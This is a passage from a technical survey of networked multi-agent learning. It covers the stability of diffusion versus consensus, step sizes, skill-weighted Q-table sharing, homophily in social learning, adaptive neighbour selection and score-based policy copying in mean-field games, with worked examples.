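The first agent's estimate starts too high, with an error of 1. Averaging changes the error to 0.15 × 1 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.70, so the estimate is now too low. The consensus update then lowers it by another 0.4 because the correction is based on the estimate before averaging. Both agents' errors change sign and grow by about a fifth in every round, and after 20 rounds both exceed 39 in magnitude.

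With these step sizes, consensus diverges whenever the cross-weights are above about 0.75. Few designers would choose such weights for two agents, but ordinary weighting rules can cause the same problem in larger networks. If two groups of ten agents are connected so that every agent is linked to all ten in the other group, uniform weights produce an eigenvalue of −9/11. When the agents all estimate one quantity with the same step size α, consensus diverges once α exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18.

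Tu and Sayed's theorem rules this out for diffusion. Average errors die out if the update's spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue of its error matrix, is below 1. For both diffusion strategies, the spectral radius is no larger than that of the worst agent learning alone, as long as each agent's weights are non-negative and sum to one. This holds because each agent's own step shrinks its error by at least a fixed factor, and an average of errors can't be longer than the longest of them.

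Diffusion can stabilise an agent that would diverge alone. In another two-agent example, the products are 0.4 and 2.4, so the second agent, acting alone, would overshoot by more each round. If both agents put a weight of 0.8 on the first agent's estimate and 0.2 on the second's, the largest eigenvalue under diffusion is 0.2. Consensus diverges in this example under any weights.

However, the theorem is about stability, which is a weaker property than outperforming an agent that learns alone. With identical agents, the spectral radius under diffusion equals that of a single agent, so a starting error that all the agents share fades no faster than it would for one agent alone.

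### What carries over to value learning

The theorem applies to linear estimation with constant step sizes. It assumes that each agent repeatedly sees a noisy number that depends linearly on known inputs, that all agents estimate the same coefficients, and that the data are independent across time and across agents. Value learning breaks several of these conditions. The target r + γV(s′) contains an estimate, successive states depend on each other, and team members may have different rewards. *A finite time analysis of distributed Q-learning* points out that the Q-learning update does not follow the gradient of any function, so proofs from distributed optimisation don't automatically apply to it.

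For Q-tables, a short argument recovers the main conclusion that diffusion is stable on average under any weights whose rows sum to one. Suppose the agents share a task, and let e be the largest error in any entry of any agent's table. On average, an update moves an entry a fraction α towards a target whose error is at most γe, so the entry's new error is at most (1 − α + αγ)e. Averaging the agents' tables then cannot raise the largest error.

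The same argument works for consensus only if α is no larger than the weight an agent gives itself, which is a convenient safety rule. In QD-learning, Kar and colleagues' consensus method, the rule is to keep α plus β times the number of neighbours at or below 1. The step sizes in their theorem shrink, so they eventually satisfy this rule.

Averaging is less safe when agents use linear formulas for value. Tu and Sayed's proof relies on symmetric matrices, which temporal-difference learning doesn't generally have. For example, suppose one agent's update turns the errors (x, y) in two coefficients into (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y), and another's turns them into (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). Each agent's errors tend to zero if it learns alone. If the two average their coefficients equally after every step, errors of (1, 1) become (1.5, 1.5) and keep growing by half each round. Small enough steps prevent this when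 agents learn about the policy they are following, but not always when they learn about a different one.

In *Distributed Policy Evaluation Under Multiple Behavior Strategies*, Macua, Chen and colleagues (2013) dealt with the harder case in which agents each follow their own policy but all predict the rewards of one common target policy. Ordinary temporal-difference learning with a linear formula can diverge here, so they used gradient temporal-difference learning, which minimises an explicit error function, and combined it with a diffusion strategy. One of their examples is a water plant in which each device doses its own tank and all the tanks behave alike.

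They proved convergence for small constant step sizes, even when each agent visits only a small part of the state space, as long as other agents cover the rest. When the agents behave differently, a bias proportional to the step size remains.

Later methods also tend to learn before they average. In *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing* (2023), agents that can't see the full state first combine their beliefs about it, then make a local temporal-difference update, and then average their parameters. In *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025), agents compute values from their own observations, then average repeatedly to estimate the team's value. *Diffusion Stochastic Learning Over Adaptive Competing Networks* (2025) uses adapt-then-combine inside each of two competing teams and then passes estimates between the teams. This order avoids applying corrections at outdated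 estimates, but it does not give all these methods Tu and Sayed's guarantee.

### Step sizes when the task changes

A shrinking step size, as in QD-learning, lets estimates settle exactly if the task never changes, but gradually stops the team from adapting if it does. Suppose the step size α is 1/t, so the estimate is a plain average of all t observations, and the true value jumps by 1 after the thousandth. The agent then needs another 9,000 observations to close 90 per cent of the gap, compared with 22 if α is a constant 0.1.

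When agents use a constant step size and noisy data, their estimates continue to differ. *Diffusion Adaptation Strategies for Distributed Optimization and Learning over Networks* (2011) shows that the estimates' mean-square error stays within a bound proportional to the step size.

The right step size also depends on whether the agents share. Suppose the true value drifts at random, with a variance of 0.01 per round, and each observation has a noise variance of 1. An agent's error has a part due to lag, which shrinks with larger steps, and a part due to noise, which grows. Full averaging among four agents cuts only the noise:

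| Step size | Error from lag | Error from noise, alone | Total alone | Total with four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.498 | 0.494 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.056 |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.087 |

The best step size is about 0.1 for an agent alone and about 0.2 for the group. When four individually tuned agents are connected, their step sizes should therefore be increased, or the group will follow changes more slowly than it could. At a step size of 0.01, nearly all the error is lag, and connecting the agents barely helps.

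Letting each agent tune its own weights doesn't necessarily solve this. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, 2017) studies agents that track a drifting quantity by combining a new observation with their neighbours' estimates from the previous round. It proves that when every agent recalculates its weights each round to minimise its own error, every agent can end up with a larger error than it would have with well-chosen fixed weights.

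With the drift and noise used above, four identical agents who all see each other and choose their own weights settle on a weight of 0.074 for the new observation, and each agent's error is also 0.074. If all four used a weight of 0.125, the error would be 0.061. An agent that relies more on its neighbours does better in the current round but passes on less new evidence, and no agent takes this effect on the others into account.

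Fixed weights also keep an agent's error above what it would be if the agent knew the previous round's true value exactly, however large the group. Frongillo and colleagues showed that agents who also carry one extra number from round to round, an estimate of the previous true value, can reach the best possible accuracy when all agents are linked to each other.

### Weighting by skill

Noise variance is a poor guide early in learning, when an agent's table may be wrong because it has barely changed from its starting values. Older work tried to weight agents by skill instead. *Cooperative Q-learning* (Nili Ahmadabadi, Asadpour and Nakano, 2001) introduced weighted strategy sharing, in which agents with separate copies of a task learn alone for a while and then replace their Q-tables with weighted averages. *Expertness Based Cooperative Q-Learning* (Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour, 2002) extended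 the tests.

Each agent has an expertness score e. In the main version, an agent uses only its own table and the tables of agents with higher scores. It gives its own table a weight of 30 per cent and divides the other 70 per cent among the higher-scoring agents' tables, in proportion to how far their scores exceed its own. If three agents score 6, 3 and 1, the lowest-scoring agent gives the three tables weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, in that order. The middle agent gives 0.7 to the top agent's table and 0.3 to its own, and the top agent keeps its own table.

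(The formula printed in 2001 divides by a sum over all agents. For the middle agent the weights would then add up to 2.4, so the sum has to cover only the more expert ones.)

The left eigenvector of this weight matrix is (1, 0, 0). As long as the ranking stays the same, the leader has all the long-run influence and receives nothing the other agents learn, which wastes evidence. If the scores reflect the number of observations and noise is the only source of error, the leader's variance is 1/6, while weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would reduce every agent's variance to 1/10.

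The main test was a hunting game on a ten-by-ten field. Three hunters each learned in their own copy, chasing a prey that either moved at random or ran away. They earned a reward for a catch and a small punishment for every other move, and shared after every 50 trials. In one condition the hunters had equal experience, and in the other they trained in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. The papers measured expertness in six ways. With unequal experience, the number of moves needed for a catch improved by these percentages compared with learning alone:

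| Weighting | Random prey | Escaping prey |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | −2.7 | −7.6 |
| Sum of rewards and punishments | −15.3 | −51.2 |
| Sum of their sizes, ignoring signs | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Rewards only | 9.9 | 14.2 |
| Punishments only, by size | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| Change in the sum since the last exchange | −7.5 | −47.5 |
| Speed in reaching the goal | −6.3 | −0.7 |

Simple averaging pulled the leader's well-learned entries back towards zero, where all tables started, which helps explain why it did worse than learning alone. With a learning rate of 0.01, an entry covers only 63 per cent of the distance to a fixed target in 100 visits. Noise alone would not explain the result, because with variances of 1/6, 1/3 and 1, an equal average is exactly as precise as the leader's own table, and the other two hunters should gain. Simple averaging was also slightly worse than learning alone when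 experience was equal, by 0.05 per cent with the random prey and 3.1 per cent with the escaping one, but without any measure of spread between runs, those differences could be chance.

Summing rewards and punishments failed because experienced hunters had made more moves and so collected more punishments, which gave them the lowest scores. Counting punishments as experience works better at first, but once the experts rarely fail, the novices collect punishments faster and can overtake them in the ranking. The experts then have to learn from the novices. Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour found that learning could diverge at that point and advised stopping the exchange once the hunters had converged.

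These problems depend on the task. In a simulation where pairs of robots pushed an object to a target, robots that learned alone needed 25.0 to 27.9 moves, and those that used simple averaging needed slightly fewer, 24.8 to 26.9. Robots that used any of the four skill measures tested, including the plain sum that had failed in the hunt, needed 20.5 to 22.5.

*Co-operative Q-Learning*, an undated MIT student project by Blackmore, tested the method in mazes. Three agents with 50 trials each gained nothing from sharing. When they had 100, 50 and 10 trials, a single exchange brought the two weaker agents almost to the level of the strongest, whose performance did not change, as one would expect from the eigenvector. Agents trained in different parts of a maze also gained, provided that each had a separate score for every state. Blackmore reports that earlier researchers had cut the number of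 steps by more than half with such local scores, and that using one score per agent made the results slightly worse.

Blackmore also built a maze in which old skill was misleading. One agent learned a route through a door that later closed, and another learned the route that remained open. Both had similar scores, partly because an agent that wanders lost in an area keeps adding to its score there. Seventy trials after the agents shared, many trials still hit the limit of 1,000 steps. Blackmore fixed this by making scores fade, multiplying the old score by a number below 1 before adding the latest reward or punishment. Both agents then found nearly the best route within 20 trials. In less contrived mazes, where doors closed or obstacles appeared, the agents repaired their tables quickly without fading scores.

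The experience weights of Woo and colleagues give the same idea a sounder basis because they depend on visits to each entry, which shrink its starting error, rather than on rewards. This avoids both main faults of the older scores. The ranking can't reverse just because an agent has stopped making mistakes, and a novice that knows one part of the task well still has influence there. But if the task changes, visit counts need the same correction as Blackmore's scores, because earlier visits are no longer evidence of skill.

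## Choosing neighbours: what similarity helps and what it hides

Visit counts and skill scores measure how much evidence a neighbour's estimate is based on, but not whether that evidence is about the agent's own task. This gap is the usual argument for homophily, linking agents with others like themselves. Similarity makes a neighbour's estimates more relevant, but it also slows agreement between groups and can leave a whole group with no information about an action that none of its members tries.

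### Similar in what?

In the two-agent formula, the bias from sharing grows with the square of the gap between the agents' true values. Good neighbours are therefore agents that are similar in the quantity they fuse. Robots of different makes are good neighbours if a corridor has the same value for both, but even identical robots may not be if they work in different buildings.

Players in a symmetric game have identical payoffs, but to share regrets usefully they also need to be in similar situations, as the example of the two drivers at the crossing showed.

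### Slower agreement between groups

Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, studied people who repeatedly replace their beliefs with the average of their friends' beliefs, as in DeGroot's model. The simplest case has two groups of equal size. Every member puts a share s of its weight on its own group and 1 − s on the other. If the groups' average beliefs are x and y, one round changes them to

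sx + (1 − s)y and (1 − s)x + sy

The difference between these is (2s − 1)(x − y), so 2s − 1 is the eigenvalue that sets the speed of agreement.

| Weight on own group, s | Eigenvalue | Rounds to halve the gap | Rounds to cut it to 1% | Gap that remains if the groups' rewards differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 7 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 34 | 228 | 83% |

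The last column shows how much of a lasting difference between the groups' average rewards remains in the estimates when reinforcement learners update with a step size of 0.1 and then average. Keeping 83 per cent of the difference protects groups with different tasks, because each group keeps most of its own answer while its members still pool their evidence, but it is a failure for a team that needs one common value.

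Golub and Jackson extended the result to any number of groups in large random networks, where the chance of a link depends only on the groups the two people belong to. They measure homophily, h, by the second-largest eigenvalue of a small table that gives the share of each group's links going to each other group. With n people, the time to reach agreement is about

log n / log(1/h)

and this is accurate to within a factor of two. For 1,000 people the formula gives 31 rounds at h = 0.8 and 342 at h = 0.98. Doubling the population adds only 10 per cent to either figure.

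The number of links per person does not appear in the formula. Golub and Jackson explain why in an earlier version of the work, *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (2008), using the example of a person with nine friends in their own group and one outside it. Doubling the links gives that person eighteen friends inside and two outside, so outsiders still supply 10 per cent of the influence. More links do speed the spread of news that a person can learn in full from one contact, because they shorten the paths between people. Golub and Jackson also simulated averaging on more than eighty networks of high school friendships and found that its speed depended on homophily much as they had predicted.

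However, the proof needs every agent's expected number of links to grow faster than (log n)², and Golub and Jackson warn that their model suits regular lattices poorly. Sensors along a pipeline or on a grid are close to regular lattices. The line of ten agents in the previous section had no groups, but its eigenvalue was still 0.967 because each agent had so few neighbours, and extra links would speed it up.

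Slow agreement between groups can also make decisions worse for a while. Golub and Jackson describe a vote in which most people start with correct information, but the larger group holds much of the misleading evidence. Suppose 28 of the 60 people in the larger group and 32 of the 40 in the smaller one start out right. An immediate vote gives the right answer, 60 to 40. If each group first averages internally, the larger group's belief in the right answer falls to 28/60, or 47 per cent, and all 60 of its members vote wrongly. They vote correctly only once averaging between the groups lifts that belief above one half. If everyone has equally many links, this takes 2 rounds at an eigenvalue of 0.8 and 15 at 0.98. Learners that act before their estimates have finished averaging across groups run the same risk.

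People in Golub and Jackson's model weight all their friends equally, but a designer can set the weights directly. An agent with nine neighbours in its own group and one outside could raise the outsider's weight from 10 to 30 per cent. If every agent did this, the two-group eigenvalue would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 without any new links.

### Actions that nobody in the group tries

In Golub and Jackson's model, all the information exists at the start. Reinforcement learners gain information by acting, so a group whose members all avoid an action has nothing to share about it. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (Aybas and Jackson, 2026) models this problem for people choosing between a safe option, such as a minimum-wage job, and a risky one, such as university.

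The safe option has a payoff of 0. The risky option has the same benefit for everyone, either 1 or 0, but nobody knows which. Some people can take the risky option at no cost and always do. High-cost people would gain from it only if the benefit is 1. Each person chooses once, after seeing what a few friends in the previous generation chose, what it cost them and whether they had a net gain.

In the most interesting case there are two groups, greens and blues. High-cost blues take the risky option unless they have evidence against it. High-cost greens face a higher cost and avoid it unless they have seen a high-cost person succeed. (A success at no cost proves nothing, because people with no cost can't lose.) If the benefit really is 1, the share of high-cost greens who take the risky option in generation t is

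g_t = 1 − (1 − [ h π_g g_{t−1} + (1 − h) π_b ])^d

d is the number of friends each green person has, h is the share of those friends who are green, and π_g and π_b are the shares of high-cost people in each group. The square bracket is the chance that any one friend is a high-cost person who took the risk and succeeded. The whole expression is the chance that at least one of the d friends is such a person.

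Aybas and Jackson illustrate it with π_g = 0.6 and π_b = 0.3. For those values, the share of high-cost greens who make the right choice settles at these levels:

| Friends per green | No green friends | Half green | 90% green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21% | 7% |
| 2 | 51% | 52% | 54% |
| 5 | 83% | 94% | 98% |

Homophily hampers learning in a sparse network and helps in a denser one. A blue friend is informative with probability 0.3, because 30 per cent of blues have high costs and all of those take the risk. A green friend is informative with probability 0.6 × g, where g is the share of high-cost greens who take the risk, so green friends are more informative than blue ones only if g is above half. With one friend each, the greens never reach that level, and extra green friends mostly show them other people playing safe, which Aybas and Jackson call "sample herding". With five friends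 each, g is well above half. The threshold here is 1.94 friends, and it depends on the shares of greens and blues with high costs, π_g and π_b. If π_g were no larger than π_b, homophily would never help the greens in this case.

The best mix of friends also changes over time. Suppose no high-cost green has yet taken the risk and each green has five friends. If 90 per cent of those friends are green from the start, the share who choose correctly takes five generations to reach 98 per cent. If the first generation has only blue friends and later ones have 90 per cent green friends, it takes three. Aybas and Jackson therefore suggest mentors from the other group early on and from one's own group later. They also suggest subsidising the risky choice for a short time, since a group can continue without help once it has begun to produce its own evidence.

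Value learners show the same pattern. Suppose an agent has ten actions and picks one at random in 10 per cent of its steps, so that it tries each neglected action once in 100 steps. It could link to three identical agents with the same habits. Or it could link to one agent whose true value for a certain neglected action differs by 0.2, but who favours that action and takes it in 91 steps out of 100. If each observation has a noise variance of 1 and the agent uses the best weights, its expected squared error for that action is:

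| Steps | With three identical neighbours | With one different neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0080 |

The different neighbour is five times as useful at first, but its bias eventually outweighs its experience.

Agreement within a group is especially misleading here. If ten similar agents have never tried an action, all ten tables still hold its starting value, and averaging them returns that value. This looks the same as agreement among ten agents that have tried the action.

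### Why another model gives the opposite answer

Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, found the reverse, that homophily helps in sparse networks and can hurt in dense ones. In their model, people also choose once each, in sequence, but everyone starts with a private signal about which of two actions is better. They see earlier people's choices but not the outcomes.

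A choice reflects taste as well as knowledge. If a lover of Japanese food walks into a Japanese restaurant, an onlooker learns little about its quality. Lobel and Sadler construct a chain in which each person sees only the previous person's choice, and tastes alternate from one person to the next. One person will choose action 1 if it has at least a 20 per cent chance of being right, and the next requires 80 per cent. However long the chain grows, everybody has at least a one-in-four chance of error in one of the two possible situations, even though some private signals are extremely strong. If everybody had the same taste, each person could copy the previous choice unless they had strong evidence against it, and errors would die out.

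In a dense network, people see enough choices to average out differences in taste. Varied tastes then become useful because they keep the choices from all depending on the same earlier ones, while similar neighbours add little after the first few. Two groups with opposed tastes can each settle on an early mistake if they never observe each other, but a little contact in both directions prevents this.

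Aybas and Jackson attribute the disagreement to the source of the information. In Lobel and Sadler's model, people receive the same private signals whatever the network looks like, so the network affects only how well they can interpret one another. In Aybas and Jackson's model, the network also affects which actions people try, and therefore what evidence exists.

These models all describe people who observe or average, and none includes a reinforcement learner. Golub and Jackson's arithmetic carries over best, since fusion is the same repeated averaging. Of the other two models, I think Aybas and Jackson's is closer, because learners also generate their own data and their messages carry information about outcomes. But learners act many times and usually explore at random, so a group that avoids a good action will probably discover it eventually. A trap that would be permanent for people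 who choose once is therefore only a delay for learners, and forced exploration serves the same purpose as the subsidy. Lobel and Sadler's model fits agents that see only their neighbours' actions. Specific thresholds such as 1.94 friends should not guide the design of a network of learners.

### Finding similar neighbours during learning

Often nobody knows in advance which agents have similar tasks. *Diffusion LMS over Multitask Networks* (Chen, Richard and Sayed, 2014) analyses what happens when agents average with their neighbours anyway, then gives them a way to choose neighbours as they learn. The agents use the same diffusion update, but they estimate the coefficients of a linear formula from noisy data, with a constant step size, rather than doing reinforcement learning.

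They showed that when all agents have the same step size and similar inputs, averaging beats learning alone exactly when the noise it removes exceeds the error it adds by mixing tasks. They tested this with eight agents whose true coefficients lay on a circle around the point (1, −0.5). Averaging did better than learning alone when the radius was 0 or 0.03, and worse when it was 0.05 or 0.1. The step size was only 0.01, which left little noise for averaging to remove.

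Temporary differences are much less harmful. In another test, every agent's true coefficients fluctuated at random around the same fixed values. Averaging performed better at every level of fluctuation tested, though its relative advantage shrank as the fluctuations grew. It is therefore worth checking that a difference between two agents persists before cutting their link.

To choose neighbours, each agent k recalculates its weights in every round:

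1. It learns from its latest observation, which moves its estimate to ψ_k.
2. It takes one further step from ψ_k using the same observation. The result, ŵ_k, is a rough guess at where its own task is leading.
3. It gives each member l of its neighbourhood, including itself, a weight proportional to 1/‖ŵ_k − ψ_l‖², the inverse of the squared distance between that guess and the member's estimate.
4. It averages the estimates with those weights, scaled to add up to one.

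Suppose an agent's value estimate after learning is 5, its observation was 7 and its step size is 0.1. The further step takes its guess to 5.2. With three neighbours, the weights are:

| | Estimate | Distance from 5.2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 5.0 | 0.2 | 65% |
| Neighbour A | 5.5 | 0.3 | 29% |
| Neighbour B | 4.5 | 0.7 | 5% |
| Neighbour C | 8.0 | 2.8 | 0.3% |

A and B are equally far from the agent's estimate, but A gets over five times the weight because it lies in the direction of the new evidence. One noisy observation can therefore shift the weights a lot, especially when the estimate is a single number. Chen and colleagues compare whole lists of coefficients, and they suggest limiting the further step to avoid overcorrection.

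(The last line of their printed algorithm applies every weight to the agent's own estimate, which would cancel the sharing altogether. The equation for adapt-then-combine earlier in the paper is correct. Their weight matrix also has columns that sum to one, not rows.)

In the main simulation, 16 agents belonged to four clusters with different true coefficients, one of them far from the other three. Uniform averaging had a large error. Agents that learned alone did much better, and those using adaptive weights did better still. The error was lowest when agents with adaptive weights also used their neighbours' raw observations, with each neighbour's data weighted by how similar that neighbour judged the receiving agent to be. In the run that Chen and colleagues plotted, the links with an average weight above 0.05 matched the true clusters exactly. The adaptive weights also tracked the changes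 when one cluster split into two, then four, and finally merged again, with 500 steps for each change. They also had the lowest error in a network of 100 agents with 50 coefficients each, though its two groups had opposite coefficients and were easy to tell apart.

In a harder test, a hundred sensors each tracked one of four moving targets and estimated the rule by which it moved. Two of the targets followed the same rule, and their sensors linked up even though they were watching different objects. A shared rule is the similarity that matters. After 100 steps, some sensors still gave noticeable weight to others whose targets moved differently. Even with these false links, the error across the network was lower than without sharing.

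### Misjudging a neighbour early

Accepting the wrong neighbour can hide the mistake, because averaging makes the two agents' estimates look alike. Suppose two agents have true values of 0 and 1, their estimates have both been averaged to 0.5, and there is no noise. One update with a step size of 0.1 moves the estimates to 0.45 and 0.55, so the gap between them is a tenth of the gap between the true values. The running-distance rule from the previous section compares each message with the agent's previous estimate of 0.5. Both messages are 0.05 away, so each agent weights them equally, and the estimates return to 0.5 after every update and the agents never separate.

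The further step in Chen and colleagues' rule breaks this deadlock. It moves the first agent's guess to 0.405, 0.045 from its own estimate and 0.145 from its neighbour's, so the agent gives itself 91 per cent of the weight, and 98 per cent two rounds later. The performance of an older clustering rule they tested depended heavily on starting values. When all agents started from the same point, it did only slightly better than uniform averaging while the network had several clusters, and when they started far apart, it did about as well as learning alone.

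An agent can also easily reject a neighbour whose estimates would help it. Suppose an agent ignores any neighbour whose estimate differs from its own by more than 0.2, and each observation has a noise variance of 1. After ten observations each, two agents with identical tasks would fail this test about 65 per cent of the time, just when sharing would help them most. After 200 observations each, they would fail it about 5 per cent of the time. An agent that stops receiving a neighbour's messages after a failed test can't correct the error, so if bandwidth allows, it should keep receiving messages from neighbours it gives no weight and test them again later.

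Weighting neighbours by similarity also makes it harder for an agent to learn about actions it hasn't tried. If its entry for an untried action still holds the starting value of 0, a neighbour that has tried the action often and reports 8 looks like the least suitable one, while neighbours that still hold the same starting value look perfectly similar. Value learners could avoid this by judging similarity only on well-visited entries and weighting the rest by visit counts, but none of these studies tested that combination.

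### When the groups are known

A designer who already knows which agents share a task can group them in advance, and the groups can still help one another. In *Multitask Diffusion Adaptation over Networks*, Chen, Richard and Sayed (2013) let agents average fully within their own cluster and add a weak pull towards neighbouring clusters, much like the pull in QD-learning. For two clusters with true values of 0 and 1 and a pull one tenth as strong as their own evidence, the estimates settle at 0.083 and 0.917. Each estimate is slightly biased but benefits from some of the other cluster's data.

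The pull can also be one-sided. If it acts only on the first cluster, that cluster settles at 0.091 and the second stays at exactly 1. This suits a new group of robots joining an experienced one, because the newcomers can use the older group's estimates without adding their own early errors to them.

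## Averaging with neighbours or copying the best one

Averaging blends what agents have learned. Agents can instead pass whole policies to each other. Each agent scores its policy, for example by the reward it earned in a short trial, and sends the policy and score to its neighbours. Each neighbour then keeps its own policy or replaces it with one it received.

Copying suits cases where averaging two good policies can produce a bad one. If one robot has learned to steer 30 degrees left around a pillar and another 30 degrees right, averaging the angles sends both into the pillar. Copying also avoids the problems with averaging neural network weights. (The older skill-weighted method also used scores, but only to decide how much each agent counted in an average.) The drawback of copying is that it doesn't pool evidence, so after an exchange an agent's policy reflects one agent's latest data,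 however many neighbours it heard from.

### Choosing by score

Benjamin and Abate (2023), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, let each agent choose at random, with better odds for higher scores. If σ_j is the score of agent j's policy, the probability of adopting that policy is

exp(σ_j/τ) / Σ exp(σ_x/τ)

where the sum runs over the agent itself and every neighbour it can hear. The temperature τ sets how much the scores matter. With scores of 5, 4 and 2 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. At 0.1 the agent almost always takes the top policy, and at 100 it chooses nearly at random.

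The setting is the mean-field game, a model of a very large population of interchangeable agents. An agent's reward and next state depend on its own state and action and on the share of the population in each state, called the "mean field". In equilibrium, all agents follow the same policy, and none could gain by switching to another. With N agents instead of infinitely many, that policy is still close to an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√N.

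The agents all learn at once, in a single run without resets. In each iteration, every agent does the following:

1. It acts with its current policy and stores each step, usually 500 of them.
2. It goes through the stored steps 100 times in random order and makes temporal-difference corrections to its Q-values.
3. It shifts its policy towards actions with high Q-values, with a penalty for moving far from the old policy.
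4. It runs the new policy for another 100 steps. The discounted sum of its rewards is the score.
5. It broadcasts the policy and score to all agents within a fixed radius, then adopts one of the policies it has heard or keeps its own. The score travels with the policy, so agents can repeat this step to spread good policies further.

Two later papers keep this scheme. Benjamin and Abate (2024), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, replaced the Q-tables with neural networks. Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, changed the goal from each agent's own reward to the population's average. (In the pseudocode of both later papers, agents run their old policy during the scoring steps. The accompanying text and the 2023 pseudocode have them run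 the new one, which is what an implementer should do.)

### Results on the grid

In all the experiments, agents are on a square grid and can move one cell or stay put. In the "cluster" task, an agent earns more when more agents share its cell. In "target agreement", the agents have to meet at one of four corners without being told which. Benjamin and Abate varied the broadcast radius from 0.2 to 1.0 times the grid's diagonal, usually with one round of communication per iteration. They compared the networked agents with independent learners and with a central learner whose policy every agent receives.

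| Study | Agents and grid | Tasks | Return compared with independent learners | Return compared with the central learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and Abate, 2023 | 250 agents; 8×8 and 16×16 | Cluster, target agreement | Higher, except at radii of 0.2 to 0.6 in target agreement on the larger grid | Often similar |
| Benjamin and Abate, 2024 | 500 agents; 10×10 to 100×100 | The same two, plus dispersing, pushing an object and evading a shark | Higher in all five | Higher in most, similar in evading the shark |
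| Benjamin and Abate, 2025 | 500 agents; 20×20 | The same two, plus four that reward spreading out | Higher in all six | Higher in the four spreading tasks; lower at radii of 0.2 to 0.6 in the other two |

The first two studies ran ten trials per setting and the third ran five. All three present returns as curves, which show the ranking more clearly than the size of the gains. In several tasks the independent learners barely improved.

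The studies of mean-field games also measured exploitability, which is how much one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In tasks that reward agreement, exploitability is a poor measure and average return is a better one. If agents are scattered across the grid, none can gain much by moving alone, so exploitability is low even though every agent's return is low.

Even at the smallest radius, 0.2, an agent has many neighbours. If agents are evenly spread, one away from the walls has at least 30 neighbours on the 8×8 grid with 250 agents and more than 100 on the 20×20 grid with 500. At a radius of 1.0, every agent is a neighbour of every other. The results therefore apply to dense networks, where an agent has far more policies to choose from than a robot with three neighbours would.

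The 2023 study also tested what happens when each learner fails to update in half of its iterations. When the central learner fails, there is no other learner to copy, but a networked agent almost always has a neighbour whose update succeeded. The networked agents did better than the central learner in the cluster task and learned faster for long stretches in target agreement. In another test, 200 untrained agents joined a group of 50 partway through. Networked newcomers quickly picked up existing policies, while independent learners suffered a serious setback in target agreement.

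The gains could come from choosing policies by score or simply from having fewer different policies in the population, and a test with a fixed temperature helps to separate the two. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so scores lie between 0 and 10. At the fixed temperature of 100 that Benjamin and Abate used, the best possible policy is only about 10 per cent more likely to be chosen than the worst. In target agreement, the networked agents then lost their advantage over independent learners, which suggests that choosing by score had produced it. In the cluster task, several radii still gave higher returns, probably because having fewer different policies helps there, whichever ones remain.

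### Why a network can beat the central learner

The central learner in these papers is simply agent 1. It learns from its own experience, and every other agent receives its updated policy, good or bad. Chance differences in the data make some agents' updates better than others, and agent 1's update is on average no better or worse than the rest.

If the quality of the updated policies follows a bell curve and the scores are accurate, the best of 10 policies is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a randomly chosen one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 500 is 3.0 better. Most of the gain comes from the first few comparisons, which may explain why one round and a small radius worked so well. This pattern also fits a test in the 2025 study where returns changed little when 90 per cent of communication links failed, since an agent with 100 neighbours would still have heard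 from about ten.

So the comparison with the central learner mostly measures the effect of selection. A central server could also collect all the scores and send out the best policy, or pool everyone's data. At a radius of 1.0 and a low temperature, the networked agents do nearly the same as a server that picks the best policy. The experiments show that a network can get much of the benefit without a server, but they don't show that it beats a well-designed one.

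Benjamin and Abate proved in 2024 that the networked agents' expected return is higher than the central learner's after an update, under two assumptions that they call strong:

- The scores put the policies in the right order, where a policy's true value is what it would earn if the whole population used it.
- By the end of the exchange, all agents hold the same policy.

The proof is short because a draw that favours good policies does better on average than one that ignores quality. It relies mostly on the first assumption. Each agent scores its policy while the others are using different ones, so the proof requires that a policy that does well when one agent uses it does equally well when every agent uses it.

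The theorems from 2023 cover another case, where scores are unrelated to quality. Copying then helps only by reducing the number of different policies, since each agent's Q-values are biased when the others behave differently from it. If d is the largest number of links between any two agents and agents always adopt the highest score they hear, about (1 − 1/d)^C of the gap between the independent and central error bounds remains after C rounds, and none remains once C reaches d. With d = 10, 90 per cent remains after one round and 39 per cent after nine, but none after ten, so the formula is rough. The comparison is also between upper bounds on the error, whose order need not match that of the actual errors. The settings these theorems require make learning too slow to be practical, and the experiments reused stored data in a way the proofs don't cover.

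### Does copying help when agents should act differently?

Benjamin and Abate argued in 2025 that copying can help even when agents need to behave differently, such as robots that have to spread out over an area. In their model, a policy's return depends on its base quality and on how many agents follow exactly the same policy. They proved that one round of copying improves on independent learning in games that reward diversity. To do so, they had to assume that any gain in base quality, however small, outweighs any loss of diversity, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

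The assumption fails in the traffic game. Suppose drivers meet at random, and 10 per cent always go while the rest always wait. A driver who goes earns 0.8 on average, and a driver who waits earns −0.9. Going scores higher, so it spreads. If everyone copies it at once, every meeting ends in a crash and each driver loses 10.

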